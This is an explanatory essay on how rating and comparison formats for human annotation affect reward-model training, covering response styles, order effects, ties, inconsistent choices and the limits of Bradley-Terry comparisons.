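Item-specific questions give people no statement to agree with, but they don't stop people from rating leniently or keeping to the middle of the scale. These habits vary between countries, which matters to a developer whose annotators live in several. Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues studied them among business students in 16 countries in *Rating versus ranking* (2009). One group rated the importance of job features, such as high earnings and friendly colleagues, on a 5-point scale, and another group, surveyed a few years later, used a 7-point scale.

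| Share of answers | 5-point scale | 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Exact middle | 21.2% | 13.2% |
| Either end | 28.2% | 23.2% |
| Upper side | 67.9% | 71.5% |
| Lower side | 10.3% | 14.6% |

Part of the fall in the first two rows is arithmetic, because a longer scale divides the answers among more points. If people spread their answers evenly, moving from 5 points to 7 would cut the midpoint and endpoint shares by 29% each. The midpoint share actually fell by 38%, and the endpoint share by only 18%. The longer scale therefore seems to have discouraged midpoint answers, but the evidence that it discouraged extreme ones is weaker.

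Differences between countries also shrank, with a statistic that measures them falling by 69% for midpoint answers and 43% for extreme answers, but only 28% for answers on the upper side of the scale. Harzing and colleagues call a high share of upper-side answers acquiescence, but in ratings of importance it is closer to leniency. Some of the high ratings must also be sincere, because most people want good pay. The comparison is also weakened because the first group were undergraduates and the second were MBA students with an average of nine years' work experience.

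The MBA students also read six short scenarios about management problems and ranked the best three solutions to each. Harzing and colleagues grouped 20 countries twice, once by the rankings from four of the scenarios and once by the ratings, and compared both groupings with those from an earlier study of national cultures. The groupings based on rankings matched the earlier ones better. For example, they put the United States closest to Ireland and Canada, whereas the ratings put it closest to Malaysia.

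Harzing and colleagues conclude that ranking generally reduces response styles better than rating does. Ranking prevents differences in scale use because everyone who ranks three solutions must use first, second and third place exactly once. It is harder to say whether the rankings also described the countries more accurately, since the students rated job features but ranked solutions to management problems. The change of topic could have produced some of the improvement.

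Within each country, some students answered in English and others in their own language. Differences between countries were smaller when students answered in English, by 46% on the 5-point scale, 32% on the 7-point scale and 31% in the rankings. The reduction was significant for 69% of the items on the 7-point scale but only 25% of the ranked solutions. A developer who collects ratings in English from around the world may therefore underestimate how much the annotators' values differ.

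### Designing the scale

Many rating scales label only the endpoints. Krosnick found that labelling every point makes answers more reliable and valid, especially when the labels divide the scale into roughly equal steps. For the tenant's question about a deposit, the label for a 5 might be "accurate, but omits a step the user needs". The numbers also affect answers, since people can read a scale from −5 to +5 as running between opposites and a scale from 0 to 10 as measuring how much of something there is.

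**Number of points.** Adding points didn't improve the quality of agree/disagree questions. In the experiment on the effects of immigration, quality fell from 0.44–0.47 with 5 points to 0.21–0.32 with 11. Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice of Response Scales* also reports that longer agreement scales were no better than 5-point ones. But the 7- and 11-point agreement scales in the immigration experiments had labels only at the ends, so missing labels may explain part of the drop. For item-specific questions about jobs, 4 labelled points and 11 mostly unlabelled ones worked about equally well. Seven labelled points seem a reasonable choice for annotation, given Harzing and colleagues' results on midpoint answers.

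**Balanced statements.** A developer who has to keep an agree/disagree format can include each statement's reverse. Suppose a person's agreement with "this response is honest" is *c* + *q*, where *c* is their tendency to agree and *q* is their opinion of the response's honesty. If their agreement with "this response is dishonest" is *c* − *q*, then half the difference between the two answers is *q*, and *c* cancels out. But negative statements are harder to answer. In the questions about doctors, statements with "rarely" had a quality of 0.18–0.20, compared with 0.37–0.40 for those with "usually". Saris and colleagues add that balancing puts people who agree with everything in the middle of the scale, with no evidence that they belong there.

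Showing each version of a statement to half the annotators corrects the group average but leaves the bias in individual labels, and a reward model trains on those labels. Cruz and colleagues prefer to show each person both versions and ask which is more likely to be true.

Offering a "no opinion" option doesn't make the remaining answers more reliable, as Krosnick's evidence in the first section showed, and people choose it more often late in a questionnaire, when their motivation is falling. On the better of Cruz and colleagues' two panels, acquiescence was strongest when people could answer "not sure". Without such an option, though, a 4 can mean either "mediocre" or "I can't tell". One solution is to ask for a score and then ask separately whether the annotator was able to check the response. The developer can then keep the unchecked scores but give them less weight.

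**Shared anchor examples.** Developers can show every annotator the same few scored responses, such as a 2 and a 6. In the model, this should bring people's offsets and stretches closer together. But the examples may also teach annotators what to value. If every high-scoring example is long, annotators may learn that length is good, and someone who thinks the example scored 6 deserves a 3 has to score against their own judgment. Examples are therefore safer for qualities with an agreed standard, such as whether a calculation is right, than for finding out what people value.

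### Overlapping assignments and centring

Developers can also correct for scale use after collecting the scores, if some annotators have scored the same responses. Suppose the two annotators from the earlier example both score a third response, C, and the lenient one gives it a 5 while the strict one gives it a 1. This suggests that the lenient annotator scores 4 points higher. Subtracting 4 from the lenient annotator's 6 for B gives 2, which is below the strict annotator's 3 for A, so A now correctly ranks above B.

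One shared response isn't enough to estimate the gap between two annotators, because both of their scores contain error. If the error in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the estimated gap has a standard deviation of 1.4 points with one shared response and 0.45 with ten. Estimating differences in stretch also requires shared responses of clearly different quality. Annotators don't all have to score the same set, since one can share responses with a second, who shares others with a third. But if two teams have no such link, no one can tell from their scores whether one team was stricter or just received worse responses.

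Having annotators rate the same responses can also reveal differences in values. If two annotators still disagree after the correction for scale use, and one consistently rates warm responses higher, they probably differ in how much they value warmth. Averaging their ratings would hide this difference, which the developer wanted to know about.

A cheaper correction, which needs no overlap, is to subtract each person's average from all their scores. Statisticians call this centring. In the model, it leaves

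*b<sub>i</sub>*(*q<sub>j</sub>* − *q̄<sub>i</sub>*) + error,

where *q̄<sub>i</sub>* is the average quality of the responses that person *i* saw. The offset has gone, so centring repairs leniency and strictness. The stretch remains, and the average quality of the person's batch has gone too.

That last loss matters when batches differ in quality. Suppose two annotators use the scale identically, but one receives good responses and scores them 6, 5 and 4, while the other receives poor ones and scores them 4, 3 and 2. After centring, both sets become 1, 0 and −1, so the best poor response looks as good as the best good one. In the example with A and B, centring turns both scores into zero because each annotator scored only one response. Centring works best when each annotator scores many randomly assigned responses, so that batches have about the same average quality.

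Some analysts also divide each person's centred scores by their standard deviation. This adjusts for how widely each person spreads their scores, but it can magnify trivial distinctions. If one annotator scores four responses 4, 4, 4 and 5, the top score becomes 1.73. If another scores four responses 1, 3, 5 and 7, the top score becomes only 1.34, so the first annotator's slight preference looks stronger than the second's clear one.

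Harzing and colleagues summarise a debate among cross-cultural researchers about corrections for differences in scale use. A person's high average rating may reflect a habit of rating high, a strong opinion or both. Centring subtracts that average from each of the person's ratings, so it can remove real opinion along with habit. The problem is worst when people rate how much they value several principles, because centred ratings are ipsative, meaning that, like rankings, they show only how much a person values each principle relative to the others.

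### Votes on principles for AI

Developers have also asked the public to judge principles for AI, often in the agree/disagree format that survey researchers warn against. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass / unsure" on principles such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants could add their own principles after voting on 30. The researchers used the results to write a constitution, a list of principles for training a language model.

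They scored each principle by multiplying the shares of each opinion group that agreed with it, so that a large group couldn't outvote a small one. There were two groups, so if 81% of each agreed, the principle would score 0.81 × 0.81 = 0.66. Suppose acquiescence produces a 10-point gap between a statement and its reverse, and half of this gap comes from extra agreement with the statement. Recorded agreement would rise to 86% in each group, and the score to 0.74.

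Acquiescence might not have changed which principles were selected. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, and this put the cut-off at 0.723. If acquiescence added the same amount of agreement to every statement, it could swap only statements whose scores were already close. But people acquiesce more when a question is difficult, so vague or unfamiliar principles may have gained more than clear ones. Some of the "high degree of consensus on most statements" that Anthropic (2023) reported from this exercise may also come from the format.

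Participants didn't agree with everything, since the lowest-scoring statement got 0.04. Huang and colleagues also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, which probably reduced the number of uninformed answers. Some of their opening statements described what the AI should do, and others described what it should avoid. But unless the same people vote on a principle and its opposite, the votes can't show how many would have agreed with both.

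*Beyond Preferences* (2026), which compared two AI constitutions written by different algorithms, shows how a study's design can limit the effect of acquiescence. Fifty people each saw six principles, three from each constitution, and said whether they personally agreed with each one. Acquiescence would raise agreement with both constitutions, so the difference between them should be more trustworthy than the level of support for either. Another 51 people read both constitutions and chose the one they preferred, so they had no single statement to agree with.

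In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices, rather than voting on principles. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the company's written guidelines, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Acquiescence can't affect a ranking, but someone still has to infer the principle behind the ranking. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged differences in behaviour without weighing one principle against another, and that it didn't check its final proposals with them.

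*Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers with public surveys about AI and found that 38 had no feedback from participants at the design stage. Asking a few people to think aloud while they answer would reveal some misunderstandings before the main survey. Questions about principles would also be better if they stated both alternatives. For example, researchers could ask whether a chatbot should share its political opinions or decline when a user asks for them, instead of asking whether people agree that it should share them. An item-specific version could ask how often the chatbot should share them, with answers from "never" to "always".

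## Collecting comparisons: order effects, forced distinctions and inconsistent choices

Comparisons prevent acquiescence and leniency, but annotators can still satisfice. To save effort, they can pick the first response that looks acceptable, judge by an obvious feature such as length, or choose at random when the two responses seem equal.

### Order effects

Survey researchers have studied the effect of answer order since the 1920s. In Krosnick's review, all the order effects favoured options near the start when people read the list, and nearly all favoured options near the end when people heard it read aloud. Krosnick attributes this to people looking for reasons in favour of whatever option they are considering. A tired reader can stop at the first acceptable option, while a listener has the most time to think about the last one. Like acquiescence, these effects are stronger among people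 with weaker cognitive skills and on harder questions, but one study found them no stronger among people who cared less about the topic.

Annotators usually read responses on a screen, so they probably favour the first one, as people clearly do in some online settings. In *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018), raters on an online labour market chose one of six descriptions, listed in random order. If everyone had read all six, each position would have received about 16.7% of the choices. The first received 25.2%, and the others between 13.9% and 17.3%. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used a 2009 change at Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, which began shuffling equally scored answers instead of listing them from oldest to newest. An older answer was up to 30% more likely to be chosen when it came first than when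 the order was random. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page, so order may matter more when annotators rank many responses than when they compare two.

The largest effect in AI preference data comes from programmers at work. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, showed programmers two suggested pieces of code, one above the other in random order, and counted the one they inserted as the winner. Users took the top suggestion 86% of the time. Suppose a share *p* of choices went to the top suggestion whatever it contained, and the rest depended on the code. Random order would split the rest evenly, so

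*p* + (1 − *p*)/2 = 0.86, which gives *p* = 0.72.

Under these simple assumptions, fewer than three in ten choices reflect a judgment between the two suggestions. If programmers who compared the suggestions preferred one model's code 70% of the time, that model would win only 56% of all votes. Randomising the order stops position from favouring either model, but many individual choices still depend on position.

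Users could accept the top suggestion with one keypress but needed two for the bottom one, which may have contributed to their choosing the top one more often. But they took a median of 6 seconds to accept the top one, so few were acting on reflex. They took 9 seconds to accept the bottom one, and longer still when the two suggestions were similar. Similarity made no such difference when they accepted the top one, which suggests that many of them never compared the two. Some may have trusted the order. In *Grounded Copilot* (2022), programmers looking through several suggestions believed that the tool had ranked them and that the top one must be closest to what they wanted. Telling annotators that the order is random can remove that belief.

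Order matters much less when people judge two complete responses. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time when the order was random. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in ten Indian languages, repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the responses swapped, and people gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. The models ranged from GPT-4o to much weaker ones, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner.

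If the order of responses isn't randomised, a preference for one position is hard to interpret. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They suggest that the later response may have made a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The annotators' separate helpfulness scores favoured the second response by a similar margin, but these scores can't show which explanation is right, because the annotators saw both responses while scoring.

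AI judges can have larger order effects, and in either direction. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test, AI judges chose the first response in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons, and the second in both orders for 4.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the judges in *Automated Concept Discovery*, instead chose the second response more than 60% of the time. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) showed AI judges each pair of code samples in both orders. GPT-5's predictions of which code completion a developer would choose were right 62.7% of the time on pairs where it chose the same completion in both orders, but only 54.2% of the time overall.

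### Finding out who is comparing

Random order and repeated pairs expose different kinds of careless annotator. The table shows what four imaginary annotators would do.

| Annotator | Picks the first response | Picks the same response when the pair returns in the same order | Picks the same response when the pair returns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges carefully and never errs | 50% | 100% | 100% |
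| Always takes the first response | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always takes the longer response | 50% | 100% | 100% |

An annotator who always chooses the first response will look perfectly consistent if pairs are repeated in the same order, so at least some repeats should be swapped. Swapped repeats alone can't distinguish a slight bias towards the first position from random error, since both lower agreement. The share of comparisons in which an annotator chooses the first response helps distinguish them, but only over many comparisons. Over 100 comparisons, an unbiased annotator would usually choose the first response between 40 and 60 times. Developers should also check annotators individually, because an average of 50% can hide some who favour the first response and others who favour the second.

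Neither test catches an annotator who judges by length. That requires pairs in which the better response is shorter. *JudgmentBench* created such pairs by lengthening the weaker legal answers. People in *PARIKSHA* slightly preferred longer answers, and this preference grew with the difference in length until the difference passed about 100 words.

Annotators can also respond to a cue that isn't in the text. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a French government site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. To save money, the site sometimes showed a stored answer to the same prompt instead of generating a new one, choosing between the two at random. Stored answers usually appeared in under a second, while new ones appeared on screen as the model wrote them. Among votes that picked a winner, being stored lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage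 points. The side of the screen an answer was on made almost no difference.

The researchers also found 265 texts that had received such votes under both display conditions. These texts won 57% of the time when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once. Voters were also more likely to call the same text superficial or incorrect when it appeared at once, so asking annotators to explain their choices won't necessarily reveal the cue that influenced them. The effect may not be satisficing, because Chen and colleagues can't say whether people gave credit for visible effort or found gradual text easier to read. An annotation tool can avoid the problem by showing the two responses only once both are complete.

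### Jacoby's five political values

Even without these cues, a forced choice may record a preference that the person doesn't have. Jacoby tested whether people's choices between values are consistent enough to reflect a real order. His 2011 paper used an October 2006 survey of 1,000 American adults, which defined five values: freedom, equality, economic security, morality and social order. Respondents then picked the most and least important value in each of the ten possible sets of three. The survey asked them to choose even if all three seemed very important, and it randomised the order of the sets and of the values within them.

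Each answer implies three comparisons. Someone who picks freedom as most important and economic security as least important has placed freedom above equality, freedom above security and equality above security. Each of the ten pairs of values appears in three of the ten sets, so people compare each pair three times. Jacoby called a pair fully consistent if the person favoured the same value all three times, and he counted the value favoured at least twice as the winner.

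He then checked whether each person's winners were transitive, meaning that anyone who put freedom above equality and equality above security also put freedom above security. If they were, the five values formed a complete order. Of the 1,000 respondents, 812 completed all ten sets. The table compares them with people who answered similar questions in a 2005 internet survey.

| | 2006 survey | 2005 survey |
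|---|---|---|
| Fully consistent on at least five of the ten pairs | 83.5% | 93% |
| Fully consistent on all ten pairs | 0% | 13% |
| Transitive winners for all five values | 69.6% | almost 88% |

Someone clicking at random would be fully consistent on a quarter of the pairs, or two to three out of ten. In 2006, the most common result was six consistent pairs. Most people therefore had some preferences among the values, but nobody had a firm preference on every pair.

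After the November election, 652 of the respondents ranked the values directly. They picked the most important from a list, then the most important of those left, and so on. Jacoby ignored two additional values on the list and correlated each person's ranking with the order implied by their earlier choices. The median correlation was 0.70, and 29% of people had correlations of 0.9 or higher. But 80 people, about 12%, had negative correlations, and six had correlations of −0.9, so they had almost reversed their order within weeks.

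Jacoby concludes that most people have ordered values and that a simple ranking captures them well. The rankings explained 34.5% of the variation in party identification, compared with 22.6% for the choices among sets of three, and slightly more of the variation in ideology. *Checking for Systematic Value Preferences Using the Method of Triads* also used sets of three and found that Americans' preferences among five values were systematic. Its models explained more of people's political views and votes than models based on ratings did.

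On a more sceptical reading, the people whose answers didn't match may have ranked at random. Negative correlations appeared for 12% of the sample. If people who ranked at random had negative correlations about half the time, and everyone else had positive ones, roughly a quarter of the sample would have ranked at random. About seven of those people would have correlations of −0.9 or below by chance, close to the six that Jacoby found. Some people may really have changed their minds, but he found little sign of this. People whose ideology had shifted between the surveys were only slightly more likely to have reordered their values. Jacoby suspects measurement error and calls for more research.

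Consistent choices can also come from people who don't rank their values. Scott Winship made this objection to an earlier survey by Jacoby, in which people compared four values in pairs. Four in five had a clear order, and between 90% and 94% ordered any given three values consistently. Winship argues that these figures overstate how many people truly rank their values, since some could not really choose between the values in a pair. The arithmetic supports his objection, because random choices are transitive 75% of the time among three values and 37.5% of the time among four. The repeated choices in the 2006 survey are better evidence, although people may partly have been remembering what they had clicked a few screens earlier.

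### When choices go in a circle

A set of choices is intransitive if it forms a cycle. Suppose a user asks how to treat a mild burn, and an annotator would give three responses the following marks out of 7.

| Response | Accuracy | Warmth | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Kind | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Brief | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The annotator decides each comparison by whichever difference is largest. Precise beats Kind because it is much more accurate, Kind beats Brief because it is much warmer, and Brief beats Precise because it is much shorter. Each choice is reasonable, but together they form a cycle with no best response, because the criterion changes from pair to pair. An annotator who gave each quality a fixed weight and added up the marks could produce a cycle only by choosing arbitrarily between equal totals.

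Mistakes can produce the same cycle. Suppose another annotator really does prefer Precise to Kind and Kind to Brief, but gets each comparison wrong with probability *e*. A cycle appears if only the comparison between Precise and Brief goes wrong, or if only the other two do. The chance of one or the other is

*e*(1 − *e*)² + *e*²(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *e*).

If a rater made errors in 10% of comparisons, 9% of sets of three items would contain a cycle. Even someone who tossed a coin for every comparison would produce cycles in only 25% of sets.

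Repeating the three comparisons can show which explanation is right, which a single cycle can't. An annotator whose criteria shift predictably should produce the same cycle again. The same cycle would appear in both rounds less than 1% of the time if the annotator had a 10% error rate, and about 3% of the time if they chose at random. Asking for reasons can also help if the annotator cites accuracy for one pair and brevity for another, although the French votes show that stated reasons aren't always reliable.

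Most cycles are probably mistakes. Birnbaum and Bahra, in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, looked for systematic cycles in people's choices between bets and found very few. Only one of 136 people showed them in two sets of bets. Language-model responses differ in many more ways than bets do, so people may shift criteria more often when comparing responses.

A low rate of cycles doesn't prove that annotators are reliable. The 15 art experts in the study by Zhao and colleagues produced cycles in 0.10% to 4.47% of sets of three paintings, but changed their answers 6.7% to 21.7% of the time when they saw the same pair again. If errors were equally likely on every pair, the cycle rate would be half the rate of changed answers, or roughly 3% to 11%. The actual rate was lower, probably because the experts changed their minds mainly about paintings of similar quality. Low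 cycle rates can also reflect a simple rule, since an annotator who always picks the longer response never produces a cycle.

Pooled data can contain cycles even when each annotator ranks the responses consistently. Suppose three annotators judge the burn responses, one only by accuracy, one only by warmth and one only by brevity. Two of the three prefer Kind to Precise, two prefer Precise to Brief, and two prefer Brief to Kind, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Deleting such cycles as errors would hide the annotators' disagreement about values.

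### Whether to allow ties

Developers can reduce forced distinctions by letting annotators declare a tie, but people choose ties for different reasons.

| Annotator | If ties are allowed | If ties are forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: sees no difference that matters | Records a tie | Picks at random or by a trivial cue |
| Ambivalent: has strong reasons on both sides | May record the same tie as someone who is indifferent | Picks by whichever reason comes to mind |
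| Lazy: wants to finish quickly | Can call everything a tie | Can take the first or longer response |

Wang and colleagues forbade ties in *HelpSteer2-Preference* to make annotators choose a side and look harder for differences. Annotators picked one of six answers, from the first response being much better to the second being much better, or marked neither response as valid. Three to five people judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result. In 22% of cases the result was zero because annotators had disagreed, and the researchers excluded these pairs from training. Forbidding ties had therefore turned some ties into disagreements, which the researchers could detect only because several people had judged the same pair.

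They also found that when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5% of the time, which they take as evidence that comparisons capture finer differences than ratings. But they average the three most similar answers, which can make random choices look consistent. If five people choose between "slightly better" and "slightly worse" by tossing a coin, at least three must agree. At least three agree 62.5% of the time with four people, and 25% of the time with three. Some of the preferences may be real, but the 45.5% doesn't show how many.

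Forced choices are hardest to defend when the responses are equivalent. *Amulet* (2025) found pairs such as "You're welcome!" and "My pleasure!" in a public Anthropic dataset that recorded a winner for each pair, and called for future datasets to include a tie label. When people can declare ties, they generally seem to do so sensibly. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. For the median pair of models, 11.4% of votes were ties, rising to 21.1% for closely matched pairs, an increase that laziness alone would not explain.

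A tie option also prevents some contradictions. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and members of the public could rate two responses as equally good. The two groups gave the same answer in 70% of cases and picked opposite winners in only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference and the other didn't. If the group that saw no difference had been forced to choose, it would sometimes have contradicted the other group.

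Allowing ties, however, brings back a form of response style. Zhao and colleagues' experts declared ties in anywhere from none to 25.7% of their comparisons, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group's ranking. The researchers suspect that frequent ties hide real differences. An annotator's tie rate means little by itself, but a developer can compare it with the rates of others who judged the same pairs. This makes a lazy annotator who ties everything easier to catch than one who picks at random.

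"Slightly better" can replace a tie option, but it may be almost as uncertain as a tie. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on "much better" judgments because people who chose "slightly better" were so inconsistent when they repeated the comparison, even though "about the same" was also an option. Graded answers also depend on how each annotator uses words such as "slightly".

A single tie button combines judgments that a developer may want to treat differently. *PARIKSHA* used one option for "equally good" and "equally bad". When both responses contained invented facts, people still picked a winner 53% of the time, and the AI judge did so 87% of the time. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) separated "tie", for equally good responses, from "both bad / cannot judge". The second label still covers both bad pairs and pairs the annotator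 lacks the knowledge to assess.

A sensible default is to allow ties and ask for the reason: no difference that matters, good reasons on both sides, both unacceptable, or unable to judge. This would distinguish an annotator torn between precise and kind advice about a burn from one who sees no important difference between "You're welcome!" and "My pleasure!". The follow-up question also makes a tie more work than picking a side, which should discourage lazy ties but may push some lazy annotators into arbitrary choices. Developers would still need to repeat comparisons with the order swapped to find those choices. If the training method can't use ties, it is better to set the tied pairs aside after collection than to make annotators invent a winner.

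## What a reward model can learn from each format

Whether a developer can use ties, grades or scores depends on the training objective, which is the quantity that training minimizes. Ratings and comparisons need different objectives, and each objective discards some information. Comparisons don't record how much the choice between responses matters, and scores record it only if a point means the same thing for every prompt and annotator.

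### The two objectives

With ratings, developers usually train by regression. Let *x* be a prompt, *y* a response to it, *s* the score an annotator gave, and *r*(*x*, *y*) the number the reward model returns. Training adjusts the model to reduce

(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *s*)²,

averaged over all the scored responses. If three annotators give a response 4, 5 and 6, the prediction with the smallest total error is 5, so regression teaches the model to predict the average score.

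With comparisons, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A over B) = *σ*(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)), where *σ*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*t*</sup>).

The function *σ* turns any difference into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training reduces

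−log *σ*(*r*(*x*, *y<sub>c</sub>*) − *r*(*x*, *y<sub>r</sub>*)),

where *y<sub>c</sub>* is the response the annotator chose and *y<sub>r</sub>* the one they rejected. The penalty is 0.05 when the model puts the chosen response 3 points ahead, and 3.05 when it puts it 3 points behind.

If 73% of people choose response A over response B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is 1, so the gap reflects how reliably people choose A. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives this relationship, the Bradley-Terry formula, from one set of assumptions. Each response has a single true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the differences between those biases follow the bell-shaped logistic distribution. Annotators usually compare each response only once, so nobody observes the 73%, and the reward model has to estimate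 it from comparisons between similar texts.

### The missing level

Suppose a reward model gives two answers to the tenant's question about a deposit 6 and 5. Another model gives them −94 and −95. Both predict the same choices, because adding any constant *b*(*x*) to every response to prompt *x* leaves the differences unchanged:

[*r*(*x*, A) + *b*(*x*)] − [*r*(*x*, B) + *b*(*x*)] = *r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B).

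The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so comparisons within a prompt don't show whether its best answer is good, or whether one prompt's answers are better than another's.

The reward model that Wang and colleagues built for *HelpSteer2-Preference* gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard test, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Their models trained on ratings mostly gave scores within the annotators' scale of 0 to 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful. A developer can use the scores from the models trained on ratings to discard every response below a fixed standard, but can use the first model's scores only to pick the best of several responses to the same prompt.

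Comparing responses to different prompts would link the levels, as in the experiment with advice about a scratching dog. Sun and colleagues find that the theory doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt. They also expect fewer labelling errors, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In one version of their model, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly, and doubling the spread in quality raises this to 77.8%. They assume that cross-prompt pairs are no harder to judge than same-prompt pairs with the same gap in quality, which seems doubtful when one response is a recipe and the other is medical advice.

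The missing level doesn't matter when a model only has to choose between answers to one prompt, since adding 100 to all their scores doesn't change which answer scores highest. Choosing between two models is harder, because each may be better on different prompts.

### Two prompts, two developers

A language model uses the same parameters to answer every prompt, so an update that improves one answer can make another worse. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 test examples during a run of direct preference optimisation. The training loss was higher at the end than at the start for 27% of them. A higher loss doesn't prove that the answers got worse, but it suggests that improving the model on some prompts made it worse on others.

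Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always make these trade-offs correctly from comparisons alone. Their proof uses only two prompts and two candidate models. Suppose Model 1 answers the deposit question better, Model 2 writes the better wedding toast, and the models are otherwise identical. One developer runs a legal advice service and another sells speeches. The numbers are how much each developer values getting the better answer.

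| | Deposit question | Wedding toast | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice developer | 10 | 1 | Model 1 |
| Speech developer | 1 | 10 | Model 2 |
| What both record when comparing | Model 1's answer is better | Model 2's answer is better | – |

The two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, so they produce identical comparison data. Given this data and the same two candidate reward models, a training method must return the same model to both developers, and it will be the wrong model for one of them. More comparisons won't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

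The proof assumes that each comparison records the developer's true preference without error. If people made more mistakes when less was at stake, the share choosing each response would reflect the stakes, and a Bradley-Terry model could learn them. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that mistakes follow this pattern. The shares depend on how easily people can see a difference, which may have little to do with how much it matters. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous misinformation. The model would therefore assign similar reward gaps to a typo and a threat to someone's health.

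Sun and colleagues take the opposing view that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, but not to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another. Suppose a reward model gives scores of 0, 5, 6 and 7 to answers worth 0, 1, 2 and 10. The ranking is correct, but improving an answer from 2 to 10 would appear to gain 1 point, while improving another from 0 to 1 would appear to gain 5.

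### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum's solution is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five people gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, drawn from a public Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena. The reward model then learns to reduce

(*r*(*x*, *y*′) − *r*(*x*, *y*) − *w*)²,

where *w* is the amount someone would pay to move from *y* to *y*′. This still leaves each prompt's level free, but it fixes the size of every gap. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough accurate amounts, training finds the model the developer prefers.

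They tested the idea first on a choice small enough for people to judge directly. Annotators said which of two models they preferred overall, when the models differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the right model in 90.3% of 401 cases, against 83.3% for training on plain comparisons. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, and there the figures were 91.7% and 33.3%. (They add up to more than 100% because some annotators liked both models equally.)

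The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the full dataset with each method.

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the response people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by the amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
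| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on amounts barely changed how often the model was right overall, but it was right more often about substance and less often about style. The effects are modest. Whitfill and Slocum correctly describe the last row as almost 55% more wins, but both models lost at least 94% of the time. In a simulation, training on amounts produced 50% more reward, but the simulated annotators reported the exact size of every difference, which real annotators can't do.

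Ordinary ratings don't necessarily show which prompts matter more. Suppose an annotator gives a correct drug dose a 6 and a dangerous one a 2, then gives a lovely birthday poem a 6 and a dull one a 2. These are sensible answers to "How good is this response?", because people tend to judge a poem as a poem. But a model that gets the dose right and writes the dull poem averages 4, and so does a model that does the reverse. The ratings show how good each response is for its prompt, but not that the dose matters more. They would show that only if a 4-point difference meant the same thing on both prompts, and annotators are unlikely to use the scale that way unless asked.

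Whitfill and Slocum reject 1-to-5 scores for a similar reason: a 5 isn't five times as good as a 1, whereas $5 is worth five times $1. But money distorts answers in other ways. Nobody in the study paid the amounts they gave, and the students who priced bets in 1971 gave too much weight to the prize, perhaps because it was also in dollars. Rich annotators can also offer more than poor ones. The researchers divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, which removes differences in wealth but also assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall. They can largely set this problem aside because they treat the goal as satisfying only the developer's preference, but it remains a problem for a developer who wants to learn the values of a population.

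### When the majority and the average disagree

Suppose 100 people score two responses.

| | 60 people | 40 people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 6 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Response B | 5 | 6 | 5.4 |

If each person would choose the response they scored higher, A wins the comparison by 60 to 40, and a Bradley-Terry model gives A a reward log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than B's. Regression on the scores gives B a reward 1.4 higher than A's. One reward model would therefore train a language model to favor A and the other to favor B, even though every rater was careful and consistent.

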